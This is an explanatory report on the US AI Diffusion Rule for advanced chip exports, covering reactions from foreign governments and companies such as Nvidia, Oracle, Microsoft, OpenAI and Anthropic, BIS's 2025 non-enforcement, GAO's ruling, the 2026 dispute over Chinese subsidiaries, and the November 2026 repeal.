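In an interview quoted by Small Wars Journal, Standerski said that the caps were supposed to last until 2027, but that a new administration might "arrange the world completely differently", which made public purchases difficult to plan. In February he warned that the rule could affect investment elsewhere in Central and Eastern Europe, according to Polskie Radio's *Poland challenges U.S. chip export restrictions as consultations continue* (2025). Marcel Salathé, an AI researcher at the technical university EPFL in Lausanne, told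 Swissinfo that planning the next five years was impossible "if you don't even know if your orders will be realised".

Before the rule's compliance date, the Spanish property company Merlin scaled back a data centre it was building near Lisbon with an American partner. ECO News' *Limited access to chips makes it difficult to attract an AI Gigafactory* (2025) reports that Merlin cut the planned capacity by 72 megawatts, to a third of the original, and added 78 megawatts in Madrid.

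MERLIN Properties' chief executive, Ismael Clemente, blamed the diffusion rule for the move. In the company's *Q1 2025 · Earnings Call Transcript* (2025), he told investors that an "unexpected event" had caused it, and that Portugal was in Tier 2 "for reasons unknown to us". The company had also just bought two sites in Madrid with electricity readily available, so the rule may not have been the only reason.

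The allocation of about 50,000 chips was for the whole country, but Clemente thought each operator could import that many. Filling 72 megawatts with Nvidia's GB300s would have taken about three times the national allocation, so he had more reason to worry than he realised.

However, the limits applied to whoever owned the chips, and Merlin was only providing the building. A single tenant with a national authorization could have filled the 72 megawatts from the second quarter of 2026. The rule therefore allowed the project, but only if Merlin found a tenant that BIS would approve. A landlord could avoid that risk by choosing Madrid over Lisbon.

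Start Campus, a consortium that includes an American investment fund, was building a much larger data centre, of 1,200 megawatts, at Sines on the Portuguese coast. Filling the whole site with GB300s would have taken the full 2027 quotas of about eight national operators. Here the shortage of chips could have been real, although nobody in Portugal was importing them in large numbers yet.

The Commission also planned to subsidise at least five "AI gigafactories", each with more than 100,000 advanced chips. A Commission official told ECO News that access to the supply chain was one of the "relevant practical considerations" but did not prevent any member state from taking part at that stage. No Tier 2 country could have supplied a gigafactory from its ordinary allocation. A single approved national operator could have installed 100,000 of Nvidia's B200s from late 2026, but 100,000 GB300s would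 have exceeded even its 2027 quota. Spain and France could have hosted a gigafactory without facing these limits.

### China's objections

China's commerce ministry responded on 13 January by accusing the Biden administration of abusing export controls and harming companies around the world, including American ones, according to CGTN's *China vows 'necessary measures' after U.S. AI export controls* (2025). The ministry promised "necessary measures" to protect China's interests but did not specify any. The next day, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said the United States was "overstretching the concept of national security", according to the foreign ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on January 14, 2025* (2025).

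Much of this repeated Beijing's objections to earlier controls, and the rule changed little for direct sales of advanced chips to China. The commerce ministry also complained that the rule obstructed other countries' normal trade with China, as Xinhua's *China firmly opposes US restrictions on AI exports* (2025) reports. Some of the rule's conditions would have done so. An approved data centre operator in Malaysia, for example, would have had to give up Chinese AI chips and network equipment and follow American rules on investing in China.

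### Governments in Tier 1

Tier 1 governments had much less reason to complain, and some stood to gain investment from their neighbours, as Spain did from Merlin's decision. The Commission still asked for unrestricted chip sales to all 27 EU members, including the ten that already had them. It is less clear how Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the other allies outside the EU weighed the rule's limits on reselling and renting out chips against the advantage of being in Tier 1.

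### Assurances and Chinese chips

When BIS abandoned the rule in May, it had not listed any country as having given government assurances. Some governments may have discussed assurances in private, but the talks that Poland, Switzerland and the Commission made public were about getting unrestricted access, which assurances could not provide. Wójtowicz and Zaręba mentioned that assurances could double Poland's quota, but advised the EU's Tier 2 members to campaign together for a place in Tier 1. Doubling the quota would have done little for Poland if, as Sikorski said, the original was already five times too large.

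Rubinacci told members of the European Parliament that negotiations were on hold while the new American administration settled its AI policy, according to Agence Europe. The EU accepted security standards against technology leakage in a trade deal that August (Bermingham, 2025, *EU to curb AI chip flows to China*), but by then the diffusion rule was no longer the reason.

Many observers warned that the caps would push Tier 2 countries towards Chinese suppliers. An analyst interviewed by Fortune (2025) thought this unlikely for now, because earlier American controls on chipmaking equipment had held back China's chip industry. The European governments that complained asked for more American chips and did not threaten to buy Chinese ones.

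Malaysia came closest to a documented switch to Huawei. On 19 May, a deputy minister announced a national AI project that would use 3,000 of Huawei's Ascend chips, but her office withdrew the remarks about Huawei the next day. The episode is weak evidence that the caps drove Malaysia to Huawei, because BIS had announced six days before her speech that it would not enforce the diffusion rule, and the speech does not show that Malaysia bought the chips.

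## How companies responded

Most companies and trade associations that took a public position on the diffusion rule wanted the government to withdraw or loosen it. The main exception was Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, which asked BIS to keep the rule and tighten parts of it. A company's position depended partly on whether it sold chips, rented them out or used them to train models, but companies in the same business did not always agree.

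The Bureau of Industry and Security had received 67 comments on the rule by mid-May 2025, compared with 43 on its first round of controls on China. Several companies also argued their positions in blog posts or letters to the government.

### Requests for consultation

Lobbying began before BIS published the rule, because drafts had leaked. On 20 December 2024, five trade associations wrote to the White House to oppose country caps. They included the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), which represents American chip companies, and the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI). The letter, SIIA's *Proposed Export Controls on Advanced AI Chips and Compute Framework* (2024), argued that exporters could not comply with the caps without knowing their competitors' sales. The published rule largely dealt with this problem, because BIS counted the licensed chips itself and posted the totals.

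The associations had also heard that BIS would class the rule as "not economically significant". A rule counted as significant if it was likely to affect the economy by at least $200 million a year, and the associations pointed out that the AI industry was worth many times that. The industry's value doesn't measure the rule's effect, but that effect could easily have reached $200 million a year. At about $25,000 each, the price implied by CSIS's estimate, 8,000 unsold H100s a year would have been enough.

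ITI wrote separately to the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, on 7 January. Freifeld's *Tech group urges US to halt rule that would limit global access* reports that ITI asked BIS not to issue the rule, or to issue it only as a proposal. heise online's *New export restrictions* lists among ITI's members chip companies such as AMD and Intel, and the cloud companies Amazon, Google and Microsoft. These companies had different interests in the rule's details, which may be why ITI concentrated on how BIS was making it. US law exempts export controls from the usual duty to consult the public first, so BIS could refuse.

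### Chip sellers

Nvidia rejected the whole rule on 13 January. Ned Finkle, its vice president for government affairs, wrote that the rule would "do nothing to enhance U.S. security" and would control technology already found in gaming PCs. The complaint about gaming PCs was exaggerated, because the rule exempted most gaming chips. Nvidia also accused the government of trying to "rig market outcomes".

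Nvidia had more to lose than any other chip company because it made most of the chips that the caps covered. The rule also favoured large American cloud companies over Nvidia's other customers in Tier 2 countries. Amazon, Google and Microsoft design their own AI chips, so Nvidia had reason to want a wider range of buyers.

In its comment to BIS, the Semiconductor Industry Association (2025) asked for a "significant rethink". It wanted BIS to base the tiers on its existing country groups and complained that "more than twenty" NATO allies were in Tier 2, though the actual number was 19. Putting every country in columns A:5 and A:6 into Tier 1 would have moved up Poland and Switzerland, but also Singapore, a trading hub where diversion was a particular concern.

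SIA also warned that the caps would distort competition because companies would apply for licences early and ask for more chips than they needed, partly to keep rivals from getting them. BIS's requirement for a purchase order or firm contract would have made this expensive, though a large cloud company might have thought it worth the money.

Some of SIA's objections concerned manufacturing. Another BIS rule, published the same week, presumed that most advanced wafers and unfinished chips were destined for data centres. SIA feared that BIS would count an unfinished chip against the allocation of every country it passed through. In its example, chips with a TPP of 0.9 million used up 2.7 million of the countries' combined allocations. The exception for supply chains would probably have prevented much of this. SIA's objection about repairs was stronger, because the exception did not cover them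 and a company might have needed a licence to send a faulty chip to a service centre.

SIA added, accurately, that people could use AI chips without possessing them and that chip companies could not control this. The comment directed BIS's attention to the cloud companies.

### Cloud companies

Oracle wanted BIS to withdraw the rule and start again with a proposal. In *America Last* (2025), Ken Glueck, an Oracle executive vice president, called the rule "arbitrary market allocation". He said that the leaked draft had listed 20 favoured countries and that Poland and Switzerland had dropped off the list before publication.

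Oracle expected to be eligible for the universal authorization, so Glueck worked through its limits of 50, 25 and 7 per cent. He divided the 25 per cent limit for all Tier 2 countries by the 7 per cent limit for each one, which gives about 3.6, and concluded that the rule shrank 143 Tier 2 countries to three and a half and left most of the others with nothing. He misread the result, which meant that a company using its full 25 per cent had to spread its chips over at least four Tier 2 countries. It could have spread the same chips over forty.

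His objection to using percentages at all was better. A company could put more chips in Malaysia if it installed more for gamers in the United States, although the American chips had no effect on how dangerous the Malaysian ones were. This is a fair criticism of the limits as a way to prevent diversion, but it matters less for BIS's other aim of keeping most computing power in the United States and allied countries, because a percentage measures that directly.

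Glueck also wrote that no data centre abroad could meet the FedRAMP High standard, because one of its controls requires a site under US jurisdiction. BIS can hardly have meant to include that control, since it was applying the standard to sites around the world. The cost of meeting the standard was a more serious problem. Oracle had been through the FedRAMP High approval process, and Glueck said that the thousands of existing commercial data centres outside the United States did not meet the standard and had no reason to.

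Microsoft was also likely to get the universal authorization, but it asked for narrower changes. Its *The Trump administration can avoid a strategic misstep* (2025) called on the government to drop the caps and stop putting "American friends and allies" in Tier 2, while keeping the security standards. The paper named nine countries where Microsoft and other American companies had significant data centre operations: Switzerland, Poland, Greece, Singapore, India, Indonesia, Israel, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. It mainly argued that customers there would look elsewhere, probably to China, if they doubted that they could buy enough computing power in future.

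The company's own figures suggest that the limits would not have held it back much at first. It planned to spend $80 billion on AI infrastructure that year, more than half of it in the United States, and had just announced a $700 million expansion in Poland. BIS measured computing power, not spending, but if the two were roughly proportional:

- the 7% limit would have allowed about $5.6 billion of that year's spending in Poland, eight times the announced amount;
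- the 25% limit would have allowed about $20 billion across all Tier 2 countries;
- even without the authorization, and with the whole $700 million spent on H100s, Microsoft would have bought about 28,000 chips, a little over half of Poland's allocation.

A customer in Warsaw might still have worried about the years after 2027, or about whether BIS would approve Microsoft at all. But Microsoft could have reassured its customers about supply more easily than a local competitor without approval could, so the rule might have brought Microsoft business.

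Oracle had less room under the 7% limit. In October 2024 it had announced that it would invest more than $6.5 billion in Malaysia. On the same rough assumption, it would have needed to invest about $93 billion worldwide to keep Malaysia's share within that limit. The Malaysian investment was to take several years and included more than chips, but the comparison may help explain why Oracle wanted the whole rule withdrawn and Microsoft did not.

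Microsoft also had a commercial reason to keep the security standards, because it could meet them more easily than most of its competitors. Fortune (2025) reports that Microsoft wanted chips sold only to data centres that the US government had certified as secure. Microsoft said this would keep Chinese companies from renting chips through small providers in Asia and the Middle East. The restriction would have addressed a gap in the controls, but also made it harder for those providers to compete with Microsoft. Google, another likely universal operator, asked the government to avoid "disproportionate burdens on U.S. cloud service providers", according to Just Security.

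Smaller American cloud companies stood to lose more than large ones. SIA argued that the universal authorization seemed designed to create a "global oligopoly" of large providers. A start-up with no data centres in the United States could not have used the authorization to build in India, because American operators had to keep half their computing power at home. It could have applied instead for a national authorization, with a quota that did not depend on its size. But it would have had to give BIS a list of its customers and pay for the same security measures as Microsoft with far less revenue.

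### Model developers

OpenAI wanted to keep the three tiers but change which countries were in them. In March 2025, it sent its proposals to the White House science office, which was preparing a national plan for AI, rather than to BIS (OpenAI, 2025). Tier 1 would include countries that committed to "democratic AI principles" and posed a relatively low risk of diversion. Tier 2 would include only countries with a history of failing to prevent diversion, with a clear way for them to move up. OpenAI also wanted to end the country caps and coordinate bans on Huawei's chips.

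These criteria would have given governments a reason for their placement and a way to change it, which BIS had not done. However, OpenAI did not make clear where it would place a country that had prevented diversion but would not commit to the principles. It also did not make clear how many cases of smuggling count as a "history", which could decide whether Singapore was treated as an ally or a risk.

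OpenAI said that more than 400 million people around the world used ChatGPT, so it had a commercial interest in building data centres close to them. In May it announced a large data centre project in the United Arab Emirates, which the diffusion rule had put in Tier 2. A ban on Chinese hardware would have done OpenAI little harm and could have held back Chinese competitors such as DeepSeek.

Anthropic disagreed with most of the industry about whether American companies should build data centres abroad on this scale. Its *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) argued that there was not enough grid equipment or AI chips to build both in the United States and overseas in the near term. It also argued that, without controls, foreign subsidies would draw data centres abroad, as had happened with solar panel and battery manufacturing. Microsoft, by contrast, argued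 that its ability to keep investing in the United States depended partly on selling services abroad.

Anthropic could have benefited from the rule in two ways, though that doesn't make its argument wrong. It sold no chips and rented most of its computing power from American cloud companies. If chips were as scarce as it said, a cap on foreign buyers would have left more of them for American developers, including Anthropic. It also competed with the Chinese developers that it wanted the rule to hold back.

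The company proposed lowering the small-order limit of about 1,700 H100s a year. It said that this many chips cost about $40 million and that smugglers could exploit the exception. It did not suggest a new limit, but wanted the four departments that judged data centre applications to set one.

Anthropic's *Securing America's compute advantage* (2025) describes the risk that buyers would make several purchases just under the 1,700-H100 limit for importing without a licence. But the limit was a yearly total, so a smuggler would have needed several front companies. Halving it to 850 would have doubled the number of front companies needed to import 51,000 H100s in a year, from 30 to 60. It would also have required a university buying 1,000 chips for research to get a licence. Glueck had called the exception in the draft "almost meaningless" because it allowed so few chips. Both could be right,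 since 1,700 H100s can be too few to matter to a cloud company and still be worth smuggling.

Under Anthropic's other proposed threshold, a country with a high risk of smuggling would have to sign an agreement with the United States before it could host data centres with more than 50,000 chips from American companies. The country would have to align its export controls with American ones, act against smuggling and remote access by China, and stop its companies from working with the Chinese military.

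Anthropic's threshold of 50,000 chips is almost the same as the country allocation of 49,901 H100s, but BIS counted computing power rather than chips, and 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300s have nearly four times the TPP of 50,000 H100s. BIS also excluded approved operators' chips from the allocation, an exemption Anthropic did not propose. It is unclear from Anthropic's wording whether the threshold applied to each data centre or to the whole country. Although Anthropic asked for less access in some respects, it also wanted Tier 2 countries with good security to be able to get more chips or move up a tier.

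Some of Anthropic's evidence of smuggling was weak. It mentioned processors hidden in a fake pregnancy bump, but the article it cited was about ordinary Intel processors. Another case it cited involved 53,000 chips worth $12 million, or about $226 each, which is far too cheap for H100-class AI chips. An Nvidia spokesperson told CNBC that American companies should not "tell tall tales" about such smuggling. Anthropic also cited a much more relevant case, a $390 million fraud in Singapore over servers with Nvidia chips.

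Anthropic asked BIS not to delay the rule while revising it, arguing that Chinese companies would use the time to stockpile chips. It pointed out that they had ordered $16 billion worth of Nvidia's H20s before the United States restricted them in April 2025.

### Estimates of lost sales

Nvidia, Microsoft and SIA all predicted lost markets, but none estimated how much they would lose. Glueck (2025), writing for Oracle about the draft in *Export Control Diffusion Confusion*, said the rule would shrink the global chip market for American companies by 80%. He cited a newspaper article but showed no calculation.

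If Glueck meant the whole market, 80% is too high, because customers in the United States accounted for about 47% of Nvidia's revenue in the year to January 2025 and the rule did not restrict sales there. If he meant only exports, 80% would be right only if Tier 2 countries bought at least that share of exports and the caps stopped nearly all of those purchases.

It would have been difficult to make a better estimate from Nvidia's accounts, which sorted revenue by customers' billing location. Singapore accounted for 18% of the company's revenue that year but less than 2% of its shipments by value. An estimate would also have to allow for chips that Nvidia could have sold elsewhere. If chips were scarce, a buyer in Texas would have taken the ones a Malaysian company could not import, and Nvidia would have lost little at first. SIA was more worried about losing sales gradually as foreign customers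 built their systems around other companies' chips.

Nvidia's sales grew quickly after BIS dropped the rule. Its revenue was $44.1 billion in the quarter that ended in April 2025, including $4.6 billion from the H20, a chip it had designed for China. In the quarter that ended in October, its revenue was $57.0 billion, with hardly any from the H20. Excluding the H20, revenue rose by about 44% in six months.

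Dropping the rule may not have caused the growth, because Nvidia's sales in 2025 might have been much the same under it. American cloud companies were buying much of the hardware for data centres in the United States, which the caps would not have affected, and few Tier 2 countries were likely to reach their caps that year. Revenue had also risen by 12% in the quarter that ended in April, while companies still expected to have to follow the rule.

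The forecast that capped countries would turn to Chinese suppliers is even harder to check against these figures. It concerned buyers' behavior over several years under the caps, and BIS abandoned the caps before buyers had to decide whether to switch.

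## From non-enforcement in May 2025 to repeal in November 2026

On 13 May 2025, two days before most companies had to start complying with the diffusion rule, BIS announced a plan to repeal it and told its officials not to enforce it in the meantime. Many news reports treated this as the repeal itself. Engadget's *President Biden's rule restricting US AI chip exports has been rescinded*, for example, reported that the Commerce Department had rescinded the rule that day. BIS did not remove the rule's text from the regulations until 19 November 2026, and it kept two parts.

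People use "the rescission" for three acts with different legal effects. Announcing a repeal does not by itself change the law. An order not to enforce a rule removes most of the risk of breaking it while the order lasts, but the rule is still law. Only removing the rule's text ends the legal duty to comply. The diffusion rule remained law for eighteen months after BIS said it would not enforce it, and exporters were unsure which parts still bound them.

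### The announcement of 13 May 2025

According to Jenner & Block's *What’s Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, the Commerce Department had already called the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and promised "a much simpler rule" in its place. Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* reports that Nvidia welcomed the news the week before the formal announcement. Lisa Su, chief executive of the chip company AMD, told a Senate committee that her company was also happy. OpenAI's Sam Altman told the same committee that "winning diffusion instead of stopping diffusion" seemed roughly the right aim, but that some guardrails would still be necessary.

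BIS gave its reasons in a press release, *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025). It said the new requirements would have stifled American innovation and burdened companies, and that the rule would have damaged relations with dozens of countries "by downgrading them to second-tier status". Poland, Switzerland and Portugal had given BIS plenty of evidence for the claim about status. BIS gave no figures for the burden on companies or the harm to innovation.

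It also did not dispute that chips might reach China through other countries. On the same day, it issued three guidance documents about Chinese chips, the training of Chinese AI models and diversion. It objected to the rule's method but left open what a better one would be.

Jeffery Kessler, the under secretary who headed BIS, gave the order not to enforce the rule. BIS said it would publish a regulation "formalizing the rescission" and issue a replacement later. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance on Huawei ICs* (2025) noted that BIS gave no timetable for the replacement and did not describe its contents. Engadget thought the replacement might become part of the tariff negotiations then under way.

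BIS published two slightly different versions of the press release. In the PDF, dated 12 May, it wrote that it had "initiated" a rescission, and on the web page, dated 13 May, that it had "announced" one. The Commerce Department later said it had only begun the rescission process.

### In force but not enforced

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, examined the rule's legal status after Senator Elizabeth Warren asked in November 2025 whether BIS should have reported the rescission to Congress under the Congressional Review Act. That law requires an agency to send each new rule to both houses and to the head of GAO before the rule can take effect. Congress then has 60 days to use a special procedure to reject it.

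GAO's decision *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (12 May 2026) treats the planned repeal and the non-enforcement policy separately. The repeal was not yet final, so there was nothing for Congress to review. But GAO found that the non-enforcement policy was final, applied to everyone the diffusion rule covered, and changed their obligations. It therefore counted as a rule, and BIS should have reported it.

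The Commerce Department had argued that the press release was only a first step towards a new regulation, and that BIS was merely telling the public how it would use its discretion. The department relied on a federal appeals court's test for whether an agency's action is final. GAO answered that the test governs when a private party can sue, not when Congress can review a rule.

GAO also compared the policy with two earlier cases. In 2024 it had decided that draft guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology was not a rule, because the institute was asking for comments and meant to revise the draft. In January 2026 it had decided that a press statement from the credit union regulator was a rule, because the statement freed some credit unions from reporting their overdraft fee income. BIS's policy was closer to the second case, because BIS had freed companies from licensing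 and reporting duties and had not asked for comments or described any further step before the policy applied.

The law firm Pillsbury (2026) concluded that the diffusion rule remained in effect "without a legally valid action to exempt compliance". Little changed for exporters in practice. GAO cannot order an agency to enforce a rule, and although Congress could have voted to overturn the non-enforcement policy, President Trump could have vetoed the resolution. BIS continued not to enforce the rule, and Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls* (2026) noted mid-year that the text was still in the Code of Federal Regulations.

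If an American exporter had sold 5,000 H100s to a Polish company in September 2025 without a licence, the sale would have broken the rule as written, because the order would have been too large for the small-order exception. BIS had said it would not enforce the rule, but the government generally has five years to bring an export case, so a later administration could in theory have pursued the exporter. The exporter could then have cited BIS's announcement in its defence.

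Non-enforcement is harder to apply to the parts of the rule that gave permission, because a company that relies on a licence exception needs the exception to be legally valid. GAO thought the policy had suspended the rule's licence exceptions along with its requirements. Yet in guidance issued later that month, BIS referred exporters to a list of available exceptions that the diffusion rule had revised. Morrison Foerster says the status of provisions that had put BIS's earlier guidance into the regulations was particularly uncertain. Exporters could not tell whether BIS had abandoned those provisions or still held the views behind them.

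### Did Chinese subsidiaries abroad still need a licence?

The most serious doubt was about companies such as a Chinese cloud provider's subsidiary in Singapore. BIS had put the 2023 headquarters test for such buyers in § 744.23 of the export regulations, which covers particular users and uses, while the requirements for particular countries were in § 742.6.

The diffusion rule imposed a worldwide license requirement on the most powerful chips (the ".a" chips, such as the H100). This made a separate requirement for Chinese subsidiaries unnecessary, so BIS removed the ".a" chips from § 744.23 and left only the weaker ".b" chips and high-bandwidth memory. The table compares the two versions, using the text that AGORA reproduces.

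| Sale | Source of the licence requirement before the diffusion rule | Source under the diffusion rule |
|---|---|---|
| H100s to a company in Shanghai | § 742.6, list of countries | § 742.6, worldwide requirement |
| H100s to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore | § 744.23, headquarters test | § 742.6, worldwide requirement |
| H100s to a Singaporean company in Singapore | None | § 742.6, worldwide requirement |
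| Weaker ".b" chips to the Chinese subsidiary in Singapore | § 744.23, headquarters test | § 744.23, headquarters test |

BIS then announced that it would not enforce the diffusion rule. If that meant ignoring the worldwide licence requirement altogether, the Chinese subsidiary could buy H100s without risking a penalty, but would still need a licence for less powerful chips.

This reading goes too far, however, because the worldwide requirement had also replaced the older one for ".a" chips going to China. If BIS had ignored it altogether, a seller could have shipped H100s straight to Shanghai, which BIS plainly did not intend. BIS must therefore have meant to keep enforcing some of the paragraph, and the question is how much.

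BIS probably meant to return to the position before January 2025. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Clarifies That License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) takes this view. The press release gives it some support, because BIS complained there about the "new" requirements. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the January rule that eased the review of some chips bound for China, is better evidence. It set out a presumption of denial for buyers headquartered in arms-embargoed countries but located elsewhere. BIS would have had little reason to include this if it thought that these buyers no longer needed licences.

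But Kessler told officials not to enforce the rule, and the press release made no exception for requirements that the rule had merely moved. GAO called the policy "blanket" and "categorical". A seller who looked up § 744.23 in the summer of 2025 would have found no mention of ".a" chips, and BIS had apparently promised not to enforce the only paragraph that did cover them.

The text of the law required a licence for such a sale throughout, but BIS had not told exporters this, which it could have done with one more sentence in the announcement.

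### The dispute in May and June 2026

An anonymous memo titled "The floodgates have quietly opened" began to circulate in Washington on 29 May 2026, according to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026). It alleged that the administration's enforcement decisions had left Chinese companies free to obtain the most advanced chips. BIS responded on Sunday, 31 May.

In *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), BIS explained that it had moved the license requirement for sales to buyers headquartered in Macau or an arms-embargoed country from one section to another, and that it was still enforcing it. Because that requirement predated the diffusion rule, the non-enforcement policy covered only the part of the paragraph that applied to buyers headquartered elsewhere.

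BIS now described its 2025 announcement as a decision not to enforce the rule's "new compliance requirements". This description is narrower than the order BIS announced at the time, but it is probably close to what BIS meant.

A Saudi company in Riyadh is not headquartered in an arms-embargoed country, so on a literal reading of the wording, BIS would not enforce the licence requirement for that company either, although it had needed a licence since 2023. BIS is very unlikely to have meant this, because it had framed the question around countries where no licence was necessary before the diffusion rule, and Saudi Arabia was not one of them.

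Officials still disagreed after the guidance about whether BIS's policy had left a loophole. Tech Times, citing Bloomberg, reports that at least some privately believed it had, while a BIS spokesperson maintained that the requirement had never lapsed. It also reports that Chinese companies had set up subsidiaries in Singapore, Malaysia and Taiwan that obtained advanced chips, in some cases on the assumption that US controls did not apply. It is unclear how many chips they bought and how many of those sales lacked a licence. Tech Times reports that the supposed gap lasted about 18 months, but the guidance came only a little over 12 months after the announcement.

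BIS's treatment of data centres suggests that it thought some unlicensed sales had taken place. General Prohibition 10, a US rule, bars dealing in an item while knowing that an export violation has occurred in connection with it, so even running or repairing a wrongly exported chip can be illegal. BIS wrote that, "until further notice", the guidance did not require "bona fide" data centre operators who otherwise followed the regulations to stop using, storing, servicing or disposing of their chips. Hogan Lovells' *BIS's New Enforcement Guidance Clarifies License Requirement for Exports* (2026) reads this as covering data centres that had received chips without a valid licence.

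Sellers did not get this relief. BIS referred them to its procedure for reporting their own violations, which can reduce a penalty but does not guarantee that they will avoid one. A distributor that had honestly misread the 2025 announcement was therefore worse off than the Chinese subsidiary using the chips.

Lawyers also asked whether the guidance covered servers and other products that contain ".a" chips but have their own entries on the Commerce Control List, often because they include encryption. BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026), dated 17 June, confirmed that the guidance covered them. This mattered because buyers usually want whole servers rather than loose chips.

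Holland & Knight (2026) wrote that BIS issued the guidance during a period of wider uncertainty about chip exports. The guidance resolved one question, but it relied on a paragraph of the diffusion rule that BIS was still promising to repeal.

### The replacement drafts

BIS worked on at least one replacement that it never published. It listed the project in the government's regulatory agenda for spring 2025 under the title "AI Action Plan Implementation". In the entry, BIS promised a "more streamlined framework" for the secure use of American AI technology abroad and said it would rescind "portions" of the diffusion rule. The press release had referred to rescinding the rule, without suggesting that any of it would remain.

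News reports in July 2025 described a narrower draft that would have restricted AI chip shipments to Malaysia and Thailand to prevent diversion to China. It would have been issued with the formal repeal. BIS did not issue the draft that year, but in November 2026 it added a licence requirement for five countries, including Malaysia and Thailand.

On 26 February 2026, BIS sent a final rule to the White House office that reviews regulations, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Sends AI Action Plan Final Rule to OMB* (2026). BIS withdrew the draft on 13 March, the same publication's *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026) reports. The reason is unclear.

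While the draft was under review, the press reported that officials were considering a worldwide licence requirement, with conditions that depended on cluster size. These reports may not have described the text BIS had sent to the White House.

The government never adopted such a scheme. It would have avoided ranking countries, which had caused most of the diplomatic trouble. A small cluster in Warsaw would have faced the same conditions as a small one in Paris. But the scheme would also have brought back the worldwide licence requirement and much of the paperwork that BIS had condemned in May 2025. Allies that had bought chips freely under the diffusion rule's Tier 1 exception might have faced more restrictions than they had under that rule.

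In its decision two months later, GAO wrote that it was not aware of BIS having taken any of the steps necessary to repeal the rule. GAO meant formal steps such as asking for public comments, so the withdrawn draft does not necessarily contradict that statement. But BIS could have repealed the rule at any time without asking for comments, by publishing a notice that took effect immediately, as it eventually did. The delay was therefore probably due more to disagreement over what should replace the rule than to legal procedure.

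### What BIS removed and what it kept

The November 2026 rule repealed the diffusion rule and also added licence requirements for five countries and for data centres that supply a lot of computing power to Chinese customers. BIS released it on 15 November, and it took effect on publication four days later. As with the diffusion rule, BIS invited comments only after issuing it.

BIS (2026) said in its press release that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had directed the work on the rule and written it themselves. This is unusual because BIS normally writes export controls itself, and the Treasury is not among the four departments that judged data centre applications. BIS did not explain the statement, but it suggests that others had taken over the replacement after BIS's own draft failed.

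The list of what BIS removed comes mainly from Gayed, whose investment newsletter goes through the amendments section by section, and from Morrison Foerster.

| Part of the diffusion rule | What BIS did in November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Worldwide licence requirement for ".a" chips | Replaced it with requirements for particular countries |
| The list of Tier 1 countries, and the country allocations | Removed |
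| License Exception AIA, for buyers in Tier 1 | Removed |
| License Exception LPP, for small orders | Removed |
| Entry 4E091 and the licence requirement for model weights | Removed |
| Foreign direct product rule for model weights, and red flag 28 | Removed |
| License Exception Advanced Compute Manufacturing (ACM) | Kept |
| Worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for chips | Kept |

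For most of the world, the repeal restored the legal position at the end of 2024. A Polish or Swiss company could again buy H100s in any quantity without a licence, unless it planned to supply a lot of computing power to customers from Macau or an arms-embargoed country. An American developer could send the weights of a closed model to a company in Brazil without a licence under 4E091. Morrison Foerster says the repeal also restored the older licence requirements for countries in Group D, which the diffusion rule had merged into the worldwide requirement.

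License Exception ACM was the diffusion rule's exception for supply chains. It lets companies that are not government-owned send chips abroad for development, production or storage without a licence, provided that the finished products are not ultimately going to Macau or an arms-embargoed country. The companies must record how many chips enter and leave each site and update the records at least every six months. The exception remains useful after the repeal because a chip designer may still need to send unfinished chips through a country where a licence is necessary. Malaysia, which packages and tests many of the world's chips, became one of those countries on the day of the repeal.

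The worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule also survived the repeal, and it matters more. A chip that is subject to US law does not necessarily need a licence, and most shipments to Europe have not needed one since the repeal. But BIS can require a licence only for items that US law covers, and its new control on data centres applies anywhere in the world. The November 2026 rule therefore depends partly on the reach that the diffusion rule introduced.

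BIS's statement that nobody ever enforced the diffusion rule is true of the tiers and caps, but since May 2026 BIS had used a paragraph from that rule to require licences for Chinese subsidiaries. BIS would presumably answer that the requirement was older than the paragraph, and in the new rule it again described the requirement as existing law.

The fate of the validated end user programme for data centres is less clear. Gayed writes in one place that BIS erased the programme's "cap structure", and in another that it removed the whole data centre framework from § 748.15. The first would end only the universal and national authorizations and their quotas. The second would also end the original 2024 programme, which BIS had not criticised when it announced the repeal. In Kazakhstan, for example, chips again need a licence, as they did before the diffusion rule. A data centre operator there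 could still seek approval in advance if the 2024 programme survived, but otherwise its suppliers have to apply for individual licences.

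## The May 2025 guidance on Huawei Ascend chips and on training models for Chinese firms

On 13 May 2025, the day BIS announced that it would abandon the diffusion rule, it issued three guidance documents for companies that sell, buy or run AI chips. One warned against using Chinese AI chips, particularly Huawei's Ascend series. The others dealt with training AI models for Chinese customers and with diversion. In all three, BIS relied on companies to find out more about their suppliers and customers rather than setting tiers or quotas.

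Guidance cannot create a new licence requirement. But many US export rules apply only to people who know certain facts, and a public warning makes it harder to deny knowing them. Mondaq's *US Export Controls on AI Diffusion Officially Paused* points out that the documents can therefore give exporters the "knowledge" that makes a licence necessary.

### General Prohibition 10

The warning about Chinese chips relied on General Prohibition 10, which bars people from dealing in items they know are connected with an export violation. Most export rules govern shipments, but this one also covers what people do with an item after it arrives, including buying, financing, storing, using, transporting and servicing it. It applies even to people who had no part in the original violation.

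Lichtenbaum (2025) explains in *Unpacking The BIS Guidance On Chinese AI Chip Use* that knowledge includes awareness of a "high probability" that a violation has occurred. Lichtenbaum, a lawyer who used to run export administration at the Commerce Department, writes that BIS had mostly applied the prohibition to companies that reported their own violations. A company that had exported a machine without a licence could not repair it until BIS gave permission.

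BIS began using the prohibition more broadly after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. It published a list of aircraft that had flown into Russia in apparent violation of US controls, so mechanics anywhere who repaired one could no longer plausibly claim ignorance. The list grew to hundreds of aircraft.

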